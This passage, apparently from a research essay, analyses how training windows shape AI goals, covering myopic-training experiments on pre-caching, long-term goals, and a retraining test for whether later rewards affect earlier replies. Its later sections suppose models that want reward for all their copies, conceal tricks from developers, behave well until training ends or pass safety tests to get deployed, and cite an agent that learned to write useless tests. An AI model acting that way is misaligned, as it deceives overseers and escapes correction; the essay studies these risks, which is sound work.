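Researchers also select outside the training code, by trying different algorithms and keeping those that work best. Carlsmith regards this as another outer loop, and expects such loops to be much weaker than gradient descent in most cases. This is plausible for a single choice between finished models, because such a choice can only pick a behaviour that one of them already has. Population-based training is stronger because it repeatedly copies the chosen parameters and trains them further.

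### Gradients between token positions

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text. Each prediction has its own loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token more probability. The text is fixed, so a wrong prediction at one position doesn't change the token the model reads at the next. If we draw each prediction as a decision in a diagram, no path leads from a prediction to a later loss, and every window contains one loss.

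That diagram omits the computation behind the predictions. At each position, a transformer (the usual type of language model) computes lists of numbers called hidden states. The model uses them to predict the next token, and later positions also read them through a mechanism called attention. Write $\theta_i$ for the parameters as used at position i, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position j. The full gradient is then

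$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_i\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big]$$

The inner sum adjusts the computation at each position to reduce later losses. Treating a single token as an episode therefore misdescribes what training optimises, as Carlsmith also points out. This influence follows a differentiable route, unlike in the policy gradient for sampled replies, so a stop-gradient can block it.

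Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, blocked this route to find out how much it matters. Their method, myopic training, improves each prediction while holding the earlier hidden states fixed at the values the current parameters give, just as the earlier policy-level score held the user's state fixed. If blocking the route makes the model worse, the ordinarily trained model must have been computing things early for later use, which they call pre-caching. If it makes no difference, whatever helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

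The first experiment used an artificial task that requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x. Usually the right answer is x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. Computing the sine for the current number never helps with the current answer. The ordinary model computed it even when p was 0.01 and about 90% of the sines would never be used. Its loss in that case, scaled by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

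Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on short passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the hidden states of a finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Reading earlier hidden states lowers the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and by 1.93 for the myopic model. The third row shows that the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

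The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in tests on the Pythia family, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This evidence is weaker because Wu and colleagues started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so larger models may have had more pre-caching to unlearn in a short run.

### Later evidence on pre-caching

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. Their tiny models, trained on children's stories, reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, though the myopic models learned simple grammar about as well as the others. The two studies may have blocked slightly different gradients, which could account for part of the difference between their results. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that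 make earlier hidden states readable, while Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after those weights.

Rofin and colleagues also identify an influence that myopic training doesn't remove. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns because it is useful at one position also appears at positions where it isn't. They tested this with a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model also kept track of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. Pre-caching and shared parameters both contributed to this tracking, and the estimates for shared parameters were larger. The estimated effect of direct pressure from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero.

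Later tokens may be readable from a hidden state even if later losses didn't put that information there. In Gemma 2, a Google language model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to forecasting upcoming tokens. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for that ability, though they could examine only the finished model, not its training. How far ahead models compute also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports information mainly about the next few tokens in one task and about much later ones in another.

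If each hidden state has to serve both current and later predictions, the two jobs may compete. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated them by adding an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, and later positions mostly read the original one. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. At the largest size, a control model that had the same extra computation but did both jobs at the extra position lowered the loss by 0.048. Extra computation therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and separation for about 0.02, a small but consistent gain.

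The same route can exist when a language model learns from ratings of whole replies. Suppose each reply's window contains only its own rating. The second reply's rating, U2, multiplies the gradient of that reply's log-probability, and unless something blocks it, this gradient flows back through attention into the hidden states at the first reply's positions. Those hidden states also produce the words of the first reply, so training can change the first reply as a by-product of improving the second. Training doesn't favour first replies that put the user in a better state for U2, because the calculation treats the first reply's text and the user's response as fixed. A diagram whose nodes are replies, states and ratings doesn't show the by-product, and the formula doesn't give its size.

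### Goals that reach beyond the window

Even a complete list of the rewards that affect training wouldn't be enough to determine the trained model's goal. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might instead learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time. It can earn the same reward in training with either goal, and the longer-term one might be simpler to represent. It might even earn more reward with the longer-term goal, if the goal's simplicity left more of the model's capacity for finding coins.

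In the two-reply example, suppose teasers irritate all the users in training. A model that optimises for the first rating and one that optimises for the total rating both send plain replies, so one-step training doesn't favour either. When susceptible users arrive later, the second model sends them teasers. If the training data had included susceptible users, each teaser sent to them would have earned the model 0.2 points less, and training would have worked against optimising for the total rating.

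Carlsmith's basic argument for not expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that training doesn't directly encourage them, and penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. The penalty disappears if a model understands that it is in training and behaves well for strategic reasons. Carlsmith also thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, but describes part of this view as a hazy intuition.

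A commenter on Carlsmith's post objected to the claim that, by definition, training doesn't directly push towards long-term goals. A definition can specify which events affect the gradients, but not which goals those gradients favour. Training favours a long-term goal if models with that goal tend to do better within the episode, just as keeping a number small also keeps its square small. A developer could even reward a model within the episode for showing signs of caring about the distant future.

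Carlsmith already allows for some of this, since he grants that a longer-term goal sometimes earns more reward and that it would then be natural to speak of direct pressure. But the objection is right that a model won't necessarily ignore later events just because no gradient depends on them. It follows only that those events can't correct the model. Whether the model ignores them depends on how closely success within the episode correlates with longer-term goals, which varies with the task and the model.

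Developers may want that connection. Carlsmith points out that nobody can train a model over many year-long attempts to raise a company's profit. Developers might instead reward actions that look likely to raise it, hoping that the model will come to aim for long-term profit. An evaluator who sees only the early behaviour may be unable to tell this goal from a similar one whose pursuit also causes a lot of harm. A reward based on the real outcome could distinguish them.

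In *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), Richard Ngo makes the related argument that a short-sighted agent can be useful on long tasks only if its supervisor scores actions by their expected long-term effects. These scores reintroduce long-term aims, so the short window gives little protection by itself, and safety depends on the supervisor's judgement. The teasers that returned with an accurate forecast of U2 fit this argument. But the window can still make a difference, because real later rewards also reinforce tricks that nobody foresaw, which a forecast can't reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, only the agent with the longer window learned to write useless tests.

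### Models that want reward itself

A recent form of the dispute concerns models whose goal is reward. That goal might cover only reward in the current episode, or it might extend to reward for every copy that shares the model's parameters. The wider goal is more dangerous, because copies would have a reason to cooperate with one another and to hide behaviour that might get them withdrawn.

A model might come to want reward only for its own episode or for all its copies, and there are reasons to expect either. Most writing about AI refers to a model by a single name, so a model may learn to think of all its copies as itself before it starts learning from rewards. If its episodes never affect one another, wanting reward for all its copies doesn't reduce the reward it gets, so training doesn't discourage it. If the episodes do interact, this wider goal can reduce its reward. For example, a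 model might be rewarded in one episode for honestly describing what it did in another. If it wants reward for all its copies, it might conceal a trick so that developers don't fix it, and would lose reward for the concealment.

That loss could narrow the model's goal, or train the model to behave as if its goal were narrow until training ends. The narrow and wider goals are so similar that a small change in what the model counts as itself might turn one into the other. A model with the wider goal also has more reason to do well in safety tests, since it gains from being deployed.

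If episodes are isolated from each other, the diagram can leave out the arrow from an action in one episode to reward in another, because the action can't affect that reward. But isolation also means that a model that would exploit such an influence has no chance to do so in training, so training doesn't penalise it for doing so.

### A retraining test

To test whether a reward affects an earlier decision, one can change only the reward behind one utility node, retrain, and check whether the earlier decision rule changes. This doesn't require identifying the route by which the reward has its effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In Hammond and colleagues' diagrams, which add nodes for decision rules and for the parameters of other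 variables, the effect would appear as an arrow from the reward's parameters to the earlier decision rule.

In the two-reply example, suppose a hooked user's rating of a plain second reply is lowered from 1.5 to 1.1. Under full windows, this changes the first reply to susceptible users from a teaser to a plain one. Under one-step windows, the first reply to these users is plain at either rating.

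The change in the rating has to be large enough to alter the first reply if U2 counts. Lowering the rating to 1.4 would still leave the teaser ahead by 2.2 to 2.0, so the first reply would stay the same even though U2 counts. Trying a range of values, including extreme ones, is better. If the first reply remains plain when a hooked user's second rating is 10, the weight on U2 must be below about 0.02, because a teaser lowers the first rating by 0.2 and would raise the second by 9.

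Retraining everything can give a misleading result when windows overlap. In the earlier example with a third rating, the first reply's window was {U1, U2}, but raising U3 still changed the first reply by changing the second. A tester who retrained both replies would wrongly conclude that U3 is in the first reply's window.

To rule this out, one has to hold the rule for the second reply fixed while retraining the first. The fixed rule also has to make the changed reward reachable. If the second reply is always plain, the altered value of U3 never occurs, and the test can't detect anything. Suppose instead that the fixed rule sends a teaser to hooked users and a plain reply to everyone else. For a susceptible user, the totals are then:

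| U3 after a second teaser to a hooked user | U1 + U2, first reply teaser or plain | U1 + U2 + U3, first reply teaser or plain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 or 2.0 | 2.5 or 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 or 2.0 | 3.5 or 3.0 |

The test now distinguishes whether U3 is inside or outside the first reply's window. If U3 is inside, the best first reply changes from plain to a teaser between the two rows. If U3 is outside, the best first reply is plain in both.

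With a real language model, a frozen copy could write the second reply while training updates only the model that writes the first. Value estimates, baselines and anything else that learns from the changed reward must be free to adjust, and the developer has to repeat any selection between models. The frozen copy processes the conversation separately, which removes any influence through shared hidden states. Repeating the test with one model writing both replies would include that influence, along with any coupling through the later rule. If the assistant can see a rating before it writes again, the tester should change the number used in training but not the displayed rating, because otherwise the assistant might react to new information rather than a new reward.

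One pair of runs isn't enough, because a learner can behave differently across runs with the same rewards. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner cooperated in a third of its runs and defected in the rest. To separate a real tendency to cooperate from chance and poor optimisation, they also varied how much immediate reward the learner lost by cooperating, including versions where it lost none or gained some.

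The test measures Carlsmith's kind of causal sensitivity, so it has the same limits. If an overseer scores the first reply by a forecast of U2 and never learns that the real U2 has changed, the first reply stays the same, even though the forecast may have been the only reason for a teaser. The test would also miss a model that had learned the goal of high ratings over the whole conversation from training only on users whom teasers irritate. Changing the ratings of hooked users would not affect that model, because none of its training conversations would include a hooked user.
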